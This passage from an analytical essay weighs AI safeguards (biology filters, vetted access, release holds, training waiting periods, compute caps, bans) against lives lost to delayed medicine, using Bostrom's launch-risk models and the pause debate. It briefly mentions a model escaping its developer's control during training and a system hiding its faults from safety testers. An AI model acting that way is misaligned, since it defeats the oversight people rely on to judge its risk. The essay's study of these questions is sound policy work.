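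A bad filter also costs the company sales. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Lost sales belong in C, not L, but they give Anthropic a commercial reason to stop blocking harmless questions, which would also help patients. Anthropic said it had cut interruptions from its cybersecurity filter by about 60 per cent per session with Fable 5.1.

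Vetting users can recover more of the loss. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but it lets approved life scientists use more of its biology skills through a programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. At launch it was open only to a set of American organisations, so cancer laboratories in other countries had to use a weaker model.

How much this matters depends on who would have made the discovery. In the opening drug-design case, a year's hold protects 10 lives (B) and forgoes 500 (L). If approved laboratories account for 90 per cent of the chance of finding the medicine, giving them access reduces L to 50, which is still five times B. They would have to account for 98 per cent for L to equal B, assuming that no approved user misuses the model. A regulator who relies on vetted access should therefore ask which laboratories are left out.

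#### Holding back a finished model

Delaying a release affects every user, but usually only for one model. If a company holds its model back for a year and a rival releases an equally good one after three months, hospitals lose three months of use instead of twelve. The rival's model might also help an amateur make a virus, which would reduce B along with L. The year's delay has its full safety benefit, and forgoes the model's full medical benefit, only if nobody else can offer an equivalent model during that time.

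Pierson recounts that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 a couple of days after its release, and that Anthropic then shut it down for everyone. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had restored access by early July. An interruption of a few weeks hardly changes when a new medicine reaches patients, although it could matter to a doctor who was relying on the model at the time.

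#### Slowing the development of new models

Measures that slow research cause larger losses, because they postpone every later model. The table below applies the same estimate to several of them. The figures for waiting periods, during which a company may not use its newest model to help build more capable ones, come from Lifland. The figure for a cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The ten-year ban is an invented example that postpones all benefits by ten years.

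| Measure | Postponement (t) | L if 5% of deaths are preventable | Ceiling on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | 17,000 to 25,500 | 340,000 to 510,000 |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 240,000 | 4.8 million |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.9 to 1.3 million | 18 to 26 million |
| 15% cap on capabilities computing | About a year | 3.1 million | 62 million |
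| Ten-year ban | 10 years | 31 million | 620 million |

A 14-day wait loses about ten times as much as a six-week delay because it would apply to each new model, and the delays add up. Anthropic has adopted such a wait only as an experiment, but the table's estimate is for a wait that continues throughout the period of rapid progress. For the waiting periods, t is how long they postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Of Lifland's milestones, this one seems the closest to AI that could transform medicine. He estimates shorter postponements, of about two weeks and two months, for AI that fully automates its own research. All of these estimates are medians with a wide spread.

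The table probably overstates the benefits lost to the waiting periods and the cap. A waiting period restricts only the use of a model to build better models, so a hospital could use the model from the first day. The cap might help patients at first. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. More doctors and scientists could then use existing models, although better ones would arrive more slowly.

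A ban is likely to forgo more than other safeguards, but how much depends on its wording. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could come from AI short of AGI, or from specialised uses that do not require full deployment. A ban on training ever more general models that exempted medical systems would lead to far fewer than 31 million lost lives in ten years, particularly if Pierson is right that researchers have not yet made full use of existing tools. Ordinary medicine would also keep improving, so some of the deaths in the estimate would be prevented even under a ban.

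A regulator can rank safeguards by L only when they reduce the same danger by about the same amount, so the safeguard with the lowest L is not necessarily the best. For example, a regulator cannot use L alone to choose between a biology filter and a training delay, because the filter does not stop a model from escaping its developer's control during training and the delay does not prevent misuse of models already on sale.

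### The public argument about delay

Supporters of faster AI development sometimes speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people who would have lived if AI had arrived sooner. Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer, explains the argument on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. It holds that if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down, even because of serious risks, is in effect letting people die. Harris questions whether AI can cure cancer. The argument assumes a high s and a t equal to the full length of the delay, and it gives a large total only if both assumptions are true.

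The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026, after Amodei called for "pacing", a deliberate slowdown in the development of the most capable models. Ravi Kumar S, who runs the IT company Cognizant, opposed the idea in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar 2026), published in TIME at the end of September. In November, Thayer (2026) proposed in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* that companies shift their efforts from AI that improves itself to AI that cures cancer.

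Thayer presents this as an alternative to pacing, but the two fit together fairly well. If companies moved researchers and computing power from self-improvement to medicine, the most dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later and the medicines sooner, which would raise B and lower L. But medical research may itself need more capable general models, and then companies would have to keep building them.

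Amodei accepts much of what his critics say about the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he moved from biology to AI because he thought AI would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because of its "great benefits". But he thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and he wants them to slow down enough to do it safely. He chose to delay even though his own forecast for cancer implies a fairly high L.

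Some supporters of pacing deny that it would delay AI much. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, because the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao 2026) claims that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This could happen if, for example, a serious accident led governments to shut down AI development for years. A careful company would then deliver its medicines sooner than a reckless one, and L would be negative. The directive against Fable 5 suggests that governments can act that abruptly, but nobody knows how likely a long shutdown is. A developer's critics should not assume one, just as the developer should not assume a cure.

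Pierson writes in her essay that she carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. At 35, she had recently had her ovaries removed, and her mother developed breast cancer at 45. She has strong reason to want a cure quickly, yet she hopes for delays. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, which lowers L, and she fears that society is moving too fast to manage AI's other effects, which raises B. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result.

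AI can be too weak to cure cancer and still strong enough to be dangerous, because causing harm often takes fewer steps. A new medicine has to pass trials, win approval and reach patients, while someone can release a virus without trials or approval. The same improvement in biology could therefore lead to deaths years before it prevents any. This is a good reason to expect B to arrive earlier than L for misuse, though we can infer little from it about how large either will eventually be.

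Other people may also not share Pierson's willingness to wait. She may have decades in which to benefit from a cure that arrives late, but a man of 80 who already has cancer probably does not, and he could reasonably prefer not to wait.

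## The argument from the life expectancy of people alive today

Bostrom argues that almost everyone alive is in much the same position as the 80-year-old man with cancer, only with more time left. He compares launching superintelligence to an operation that might kill a patient with severe heart disease, who will eventually die of the disease without it. Other writers have compared the launch to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by refusing to play.

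Bostrom's paper is the fullest case that a safeguard could take away more life than it protects. He does not use the gross disproportion test, but his mathematics is simple enough that we can add the disproportion factor (D) and see what changes.

### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people alive today. He measures gains and losses in years of life, not in deaths.

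He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. This is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, just over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's yearly death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

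Let x be the transition risk, which here means the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, x could be as high as 98.6 per cent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. In a second version, nobody solves ageing and success adds only 20 years, so people have 60 years left instead of 40 and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. In this model, the threshold always equals the share of the death rate that success would remove. If advanced AI would prevent only 5 per cent of deaths, people would have about 42 years left and the threshold would be 5 per cent.

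Bostrom has warned on LessWrong, a forum where he posted the paper, that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The threshold is only the risk below which a launch would raise average life expectancy, and an average can hide very unequal outcomes. In a footnote to the paper, he allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die. The formula therefore gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as for a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would agree to.

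Under the gross disproportion test, a ban on launching would be the safeguard. It would protect the 40 years that people lose if the launch kills them. Its sacrifice would be the extra years they would have had if the launch had succeeded. If T is average remaining life after a success, a developer could refuse the ban only if

(1 − x) × (T − 40) > D × x × 40

| Average remaining life after success (T) | Highest x at which launching beats a ban, D = 1 | The same, D = 10 |
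|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 77% |
| 60 years | 33% | 5% |
| 42 years | 5% | 0.5% |

If success brings 1,400 years, even a D of 10 allows the developer to take an enormous risk. If the gains are smaller, D determines whether the developer can accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction or must refuse any chance above 1 in 20. A regulator who subtracts years lost from years gained would use the middle column, because D would then apply only to money.

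### What another year of waiting costs

Governments and companies can launch now, never launch, or wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom also asks how long a wait would be worthwhile.

Suppose x is 20 per cent. In Bostrom's model, 1 person in 40 dies during a year's delay, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years. Spread across everyone alive, that is a loss of 28 years each. People also live through the year of waiting, which gives back about one year, so the net cost is 27 years. Each percentage point that researchers take off x is worth 14 years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if x falls by more than 27 ÷ 14, or about 1.9 percentage points, during the year. For any x, the rule is

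fall in x over the year > (1 − x)/40 − 1/1,400

If success would leave people with 60 years instead of 1,400, the last term becomes 1/60, and a fall of only 0.33 points is enough.

Estimates of x vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts typical median forecasts of human extinction at around 5 per cent, but uses 15 per cent for a wider group of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of human control. It also cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. A one-year delay has to reduce the risk by about 2.1 percentage points if x is 15 per cent, and by 2.3 points, nearly half of the risk, if x is 5 per cent. This is why Bostrom's model usually favours an immediate launch when x is low.

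#### One death in 40, or one in 130

Bostrom's model produces the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the early years, so it exaggerates the harm of a short wait. Its death rate of 1 person in 40 each year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 1 in 130. The model gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, but in reality the chance is low for most people and rises steeply with age.

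Using the actual death rate reduces the fall needed at an x of 20 per cent from 1.9 points to about 0.55. The correction is smaller for longer delays, because the people alive today get older and die at a faster rate. But for a delay of a year or two, Bostrom's rule requires more than three times as much safety progress as it should, even if we accept all his other assumptions.

#### Ten times the weight on safety

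In the same example, the sacrifice is 27 years of life per person, and D multiplies the 14 years that people gain from each point of risk removed. If D is 10 and lives forgone count as sacrifice, the developer has to wait if x would fall by at least about 0.2 points in the year.

A small change in the yearly rule can add up to a very long delay. Suppose the risk x starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The developer launches once another year of waiting no longer passes the test. The results below use Bostrom's death rate and his figure of 1,400 years.

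| D | Delay | x at launch | Average remaining life, counting both risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years |
| 2 | 6.3 years | 10.3% | 1,079 years |
| 10 | 20.7 years | 2.3% | 831 years |

With D at 10, about 40 per cent of the people now alive die before the launch, and the average person loses 290 expected years compared with a D of 1. That is a large loss for people the rule is supposed to protect. With D at 2, the average loss is 42 years, or about 4 per cent, and the chance of extinction falls by almost half. This is consistent with using a small factor when comparing lives with lives and keeping a large one for money.

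### Faster progress, impatience and a better life

The best delay is longest when safety progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take years. When the initial risk x is 20 per cent and researchers remove 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom finds that it is best to launch at once, since a year's work removes only 0.2 percentage points. If they remove half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If they remove 99 per cent, it is less than ten months, because most of the risk is soon gone.

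These rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of extinction. The choice between launching now and waiting ten years can depend on whether the rate is 1 or 10 per cent.

The table shows how Bostrom's other assumptions change the best delay when researchers remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | x = 5% | x = 20% | x = 50% |
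|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, and life after success is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| As above, but extra years are worth less and less | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting gives less weight to a year of life the further away it is, which matters because most of the 1,400 years are in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years about as much as 18. Success then makes remaining life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times, and the threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97 to 44 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the effective rate HSE uses for future safety benefits, the threshold would be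 61 per cent.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because waiting keeps people in their present lives for longer. This effect is limited, since people killed by the launch would never have that better life. Even if life afterwards were a thousand times better, it could still be best to wait for a high risk to fall.

Most people would also value ten extra years more if they expected to live 30 years than if they expected to live 1,390. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this declining value of extra years with a fairly gentle curve based on studies in health economics, which lengthens the best delay somewhat. Those studies concern ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

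These changes do not always make the launch much safer. In the last row, when x starts at 20 per cent, it is still 17.9 per cent at the best time to launch, but when it starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 20.6 per cent.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

So far, safety research has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had built AGI, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. In one version of his model, they reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months, and 25 per cent for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that.

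If such a system existed now with an x of 20 per cent, the best pause before launch would be 1.3 years. By then x would have fallen to about 10.5 per cent. Another year at the 5 per cent rate would remove only about half a point, too little to make up for the extra deaths. The best pause would be 3.6 months with an x of 5 per cent and 6.3 years with an x of 80 per cent.

Suppose instead that the system is five years away and safety research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year in the meantime. If x is 20 per cent and developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than expected. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

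In his model, a hold on a finished system is therefore better than a slowdown in research. If a year of either postpones the medicine by a year, both lead to the same number of deaths, but the hold removes much more risk. This is useful to a regulator choosing between safeguards, and it would still hold with a D of 10, since D multiplies the risk reduction from both.

The plan to hurry and then pause also requires companies to stop when they have the most valuable product in the world and rivals are close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that current leads are only a few months, which limits how long one company can pause alone. If a company hurried for five years and then failed to pause, it would launch at a higher risk than if it had never hurried. Slowing research is less efficient in his model, but it does not rely on a company keeping a promise to pause later.

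The speed-up is uncertain too, because researchers may learn a lot from the real system, or the system may be able to hide its faults. Bostrom also models tests that reveal how dangerous a system is, which would give developers a reason to adjust the pause as results come in.

Deaths from other causes could also change. If new medicine had already cut death rates to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause for an x of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. Someone who wants more time for AI safety could therefore help by funding research on ageing. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably, but he does not estimate how likely one is, so his main results apply to a world in which only superintelligence can extend life very much.

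### Old and young, rich and poor

The averages hide a conflict between old and young people. Suppose x is 20 per cent. An 80-year-old man with a 1-in-10 chance of dying this year should want to wait a year only if that cuts x by about 7.9 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old woman in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects from the new medicine. In years of life, she gains nothing from a launch this year instead of next, so she should prefer to wait even if x does not fall at all.

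Bostrom notes that sick and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many moral philosophers give extra weight to people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Combining this view with the person-affecting view makes the best delay shorter. He also considers poor countries. Their populations are younger, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so giving them extra weight also favours hurrying.

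That last step holds only if the medicine reaches the poor. If it goes to rich countries first, an early launch exposes the poor to the same risk for a much smaller benefit, and giving them priority becomes a reason to wait.

How to judge who is worse off is controversial. On one view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. Older people would then have almost nothing to gain from the launch, while the young could lose most of a full life, so the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

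The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, and that others underestimate how much. It is weaker evidence that a healthy man of 80 has as strong a claim to another 60 years as a girl of ten. Many doctors and parents would say the girl has the stronger claim, and if they are right, D should vary between the groups a safeguard protects.

### Growth, income and the risk of extinction

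In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar trade-off with income in place of medicine. He asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If AI also reduces mortality, society should accept a much higher total risk.

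A simple model of this kind shows why. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly income. Society can stop using the AI at any time and keep the higher income. One more year of AI adds a tenth of a year's income to every future year, but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing those years. It is worthwhile until people value a year of life at ten times their yearly income. The multiple rises from six to ten as people grow richer, because money matters less to them compared with staying alive.

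| Value of each further doubling of income | How long society uses AI | Rise in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half of the last doubling | 4.5 years | 57% | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the last doubling | 2.4 years | 27% | 2.4% |

Economists disagree about which row best describes people, and the total risk differs between the first two by a factor of more than seven. On the second row's assumptions, even unlimited wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth, so nobody should accept a one-off risk above 14 per cent for it. Doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent if each added year were as good as the others. Medical gains can therefore support Bostrom's conclusion if medicine works as well as he hopes, but money alone can support it only if people still care a great deal about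 money once they are rich.

On Bostrom's curve, the value of each extra year of life declines much more slowly than the value of extra income does in the lower two rows. If it declined as quickly, he would have to recommend more caution.

Other models differ in who makes the decision. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two rival states choose between racing and pausing. Pausing is in a state's own interest once the risk is high enough, and the threshold depends on the gap between the two states' capabilities.

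The two findings are compatible. An elderly head of government could gain centuries of life from a launch, but the state will not last longer because its citizens live longer. A leader may therefore have a private interest in a launch when a pause would better serve the national interest. An elderly chief executive deciding whether a safeguard is grossly disproportionate may face the same kind of conflict.

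### If the medicine fails or reaches few people

In Bostrom's main model, a launch that does not kill everyone gives everyone a very long life. But a launch could do neither. For example, the system might be safe but no better than human scientists at stopping ageing, or the treatment might work but be too expensive for most people.

Suppose a successful launch has only a 1-in-10 chance of producing the medicine, and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. Average remaining life after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the threshold falls from 97 to 77 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average is 54 years and the threshold is 25 per cent. Because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40, even a small chance of it can justify a large risk in this calculation.

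The arithmetic is identical if the medicine is certain to work but only a tenth of people get it, though morally the case is very different. Nine people in ten would face a risk of death and gain no extra years, so for them the threshold is zero. Under the formula, a launch would still be justified at an x of 70 per cent, because the formula adds up years regardless of who receives them. Bostrom accepts that people in the leading country, or those who work on the system, might benefit more than others, but he does not address this in his paper.

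This is the clearest case for giving extra weight to people who bear the risk without the benefit, because the extra weight can stop a large gain for a few from outweighing a smaller loss for many.

Other critics point out that death is the worst outcome in Bostrom's model. If a badly designed or controlled system could instead keep people alive in servitude or misery, the loss from a failed launch would be greater than 40 years, and the threshold would fall again. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned system might not kill everyone, and that people could then tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. Both possibilities are hard to quantify, and they make a single figure for x less useful for describing a launch.

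### The patient's consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions it. Haggstrom accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people would be appalled to be asked what chance of extinction in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

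Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from another critic on LessWrong that a patient can still benefit from an analysis of the risks before deciding. The analysis need not settle who should make the decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails, because an operation endangers only the patient who has it, whereas a launch puts everyone at risk at the same time, including those who refused.

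A vote would give some protection against a company that imposes the risk for its own benefit. D would still be necessary, because a majority could vote to risk the lives of a minority. The sick have not consented to a delay either, so a fair vote would cover the length of the delay as well as the launch.

Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one would be that hurrying follows from a view Bostrom does not necessarily hold. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the discussion he adds that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a "moral parliament".

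Both men have a point. Bostrom does not hide the restriction to existing people, which is in the paper's subtitle and explained early on. But he states the surgery comparison as a fact about superintelligence, without adding each time that it leaves out future generations. A developer could easily quote that sentence to a regulator and would have little reason to include the caveat.

### Children and the survival of humanity

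People who consider only those now alive usually still care about others besides themselves. Bostrom thinks this makes little difference because the effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a longer wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want a shorter one for hers.

Bostrom's argument works for the length of people's lives but not for extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a theoretical study of how the risks of individual death and extinction affect people's patience, explains that people who are not purely selfish can partly protect themselves against their own death by having children, because something they care about continues. Extinction removes that protection. Bostrom's formula counts the same number of lost years for a woman who dies in her sleep at 80 and a woman who dies at that age with her whole family, but very few mothers would consider those losses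 equal.

In a related objection, Haggstrom says that he is an existing person who cares about future generations, and that Bostrom has left this interest out. One critic on LessWrong added that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a chance of immortality. The comparison is unfair if that chance was tiny, because the formula would then have allowed only a tiny risk. The objection is stronger when applied to a series of gambles that each look reasonable. If ten successive generations had each accepted a 20 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving them all.

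Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. For example, they spend far more on today's population than on nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to the next generation. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. A defender of the paper then cited a survey in which participants did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

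That survey is a good reason not to assume that everyone puts humanity's survival first, but even modest concern for it changes the best delay. In the earlier example, x starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People who care only about their own years should wait 8 months and launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6.4 per cent.

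## Future generations, permanent loss and other extinction risks

Someone who would give up a tenth of their remaining years for humanity's survival is still thinking mostly of people alive today. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives also count. There could be so many of them that today's eight billion people hardly affect the total.

A year's delay to a medicine matters much less on this view. A developer who opposes a safeguard can instead argue that the safeguard might permanently end the development of advanced AI, or that waiting leaves humanity exposed to other causes of extinction that AI could have prevented.

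### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom wrote about the impersonal view long before his paper on people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled other stars. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Very advanced technology might get 10⁴² computer operations a second from the energy of each star, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ at most. If computers can run human minds, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them at once. If each mind lives for a century, humanity forgoes 10³⁸ lives for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

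He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a mind could run on a computer. If ten billion biological humans lived around the average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, despite these numbers, because extinction would also forgo the same number of lives in every later century. Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose humanity's future would last one billion, with each year as good as the last. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. That cut would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

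If the future would last T years, a one-year delay is worthwhile when

fall in x over the year > (1 − x) ÷ T

Population does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally, so one can accept the result without believing in computer minds. The result depends on how long the future lasts and whether later years count as much as earlier ones. With a transition risk (x) of 20 per cent, the rule gives these figures.

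| Assumption about the future | Fall in x that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years | 0.00000008 points |
| It lasts a million years | 0.00008 points |
| It lasts a thousand years | 0.08 points |
| It never ends, with a yearly discount of 1.5% | 1.2 points |

Bostrom's model for people alive today required a fall of 1.9 points, more than 20 million times the figure in the first row. The figure in the last row is much closer to 1.9 points. At HSE's discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the whole future is worth only about 67 years of the present.

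Bostrom says his conclusion survives some discounting, but it would not survive a constant rate of 1.5 per cent. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, argues against discounting well-being in this way. It makes sense to discount money because people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but these reasons do not apply to well-being itself. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else, such as their children or a future generation, receives a benefit. A regulator who discounts lives at HSE's rate has in effect rejected the impersonal view.

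The conclusion also depends on the moral assumptions that future lives would be worth living and that a life does not count for less because many other happy people exist. Bostrom thinks the result would stand even if the second assumption held only in part. People disagree more deeply about whether it is a loss if somebody never comes into existence. In the same paper, Bostrom says that a utilitarian who denies that it is a loss should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive now would benefit only if they lived long enough.

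On the impersonal view, financial costs hardly matter to the gross disproportion test. Even if humanity stayed on Earth at its present size for a billion years, about 10¹⁷ people would live. A safeguard that removed a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction would then save an expected 100 billion lives, worth more than a thousand years of the world's economic output at the official value of preventing a fatality (v). No company could show that its costs were grossly disproportionate to that. The safeguard's drawbacks could be large enough only if they included another threat to humanity's future.

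### A delay that adds a year

Bostrom's formula assumes that humanity will end on a fixed date, so a late start means fewer good years. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He finds that what would happen if all progress came a year earlier depends on what eventually ends humanity.

His reasoning also applies in reverse to a delay. Suppose the quality of life is 1 this year and will be 10 in humanity's final year. If an asteroid or the sun burning out ends humanity on a fixed date, a one-year delay adds a year at 1 and removes a year at 10, for a net loss of 9. But if humanity ends because it invents something deadly or uses up its resources, the delay postpones that end too, so people get every year they would have had plus an extra one at 1.

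Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He thinks economists have missed the question because they often model a future that never ends, in which faster progress always brings forward more good years.

Ord's result concerns all kinds of progress speeding up or slowing down together, but a pause in AI training would leave vaccine research and diplomacy running. He calls such uneven change differential progress and treats it separately. If some kinds of progress bring humanity's end closer, he thinks it may be better to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delay technology. The direction of the effect hardly matters for the gross disproportion test, though, because a delay adds or removes about one year of a very long future, and even a tiny change in the chance of extinction would outweigh that.

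Ord also says that none of this undermines the argument that progress is better than stasis.

### Losing advanced AI for good

Later generations still get advanced AI if a safeguard only postpones it, but not if the safeguard permanently ends its development. That loss could be almost as large as the loss from extinction.

How large depends on what humanity could achieve without it. Let a future with advanced AI, after a successful launch, be worth 1, and let a future without it be worth w. Launching now is then worth 1 − x. A safeguard cuts x by an amount Δ, but has a probability q of ending the development of advanced AI permanently. Ignoring the tiny cost of the delay itself, the safeguard is worth

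(1 − q) × (1 − x + Δ) + q × w

This is better than launching now if

q < Δ ÷ (1 − x + Δ − w)

The table shows the highest acceptable chance of permanent loss when x starts at 20 per cent.

| Cut in x (Δ) | Future without AI worth nothing (w = 0) | Worth half (w = 0.5) | Worth three-quarters (w = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2% | 3.2% | 17% |
| 5 points | 5.9% | 14% | 50% |
| 10 points | 11% | 25% | 67% |

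If a future without advanced AI is worth little, a safeguard must reduce the chance of extinction by nearly as much as it raises the chance of permanent loss to be worthwhile. If its value, w, is at least 0.8, the risk of permanent loss can never outweigh the safeguard's benefit, because having no advanced AI is then at least as good as a launch with a 1-in-5 chance of killing everyone.

Estimates of w could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years, while the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion. If humanity would last a million years without advanced AI and a billion with it, w is 0.001. But w is close to 1 if people would eventually cure the same diseases and reach the same stars without AI. The estimate also depends on how much value a larger population adds. Ord says there is much disagreement about this, and someone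 who thinks a civilisation of 10²³ people is not much better than one of ten billion will put w higher.

On a person-affecting view with Bostrom's figures, w is 40 years divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. If w is also low on the impersonal view, the two views give nearly the same result for permanent loss, although they disagree strongly about delay. They also differ over what counts as permanent. A 100-year stop is permanent for almost everyone alive today, but on the impersonal view even a thousand-year stop directly removes only a millionth of a billion-year future.

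A regulator could count permanent loss as a sacrifice and apply a disproportion factor (D) of 10, which would multiply the limits in the table by ten. A one-point cut in x would then justify accepting up to a 12 per cent chance of never having advanced AI. That is hard to defend if w is near zero, because at that limit the safeguard would lose ten times as much of the future as it saved. The smaller factor of 2, used for comparing lives with lives, would give a limit of about 2.5 per cent.

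### Whether a pause would end

In November 2026, two posts on LessWrong disagreed about whether AI development would restart after a stop. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long period with little money or progress. According to wolajacy, only investment and Moore's law drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. Moore's law is the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If investors lose confidence during a pause, only Moore's law is left to drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

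Markets do panic, and a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres might not survive a long pause. But the argument supports a long delay better than a permanent loss, because Moore's law would still make computing cheaper. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as the remaining investors could afford, ten doublings would close the gap in about 20 years, or perhaps 40 if Moore's law slowed. Either delay would be a disaster for an 80-year-old patient, but the direct loss would be negligible on the impersonal view.

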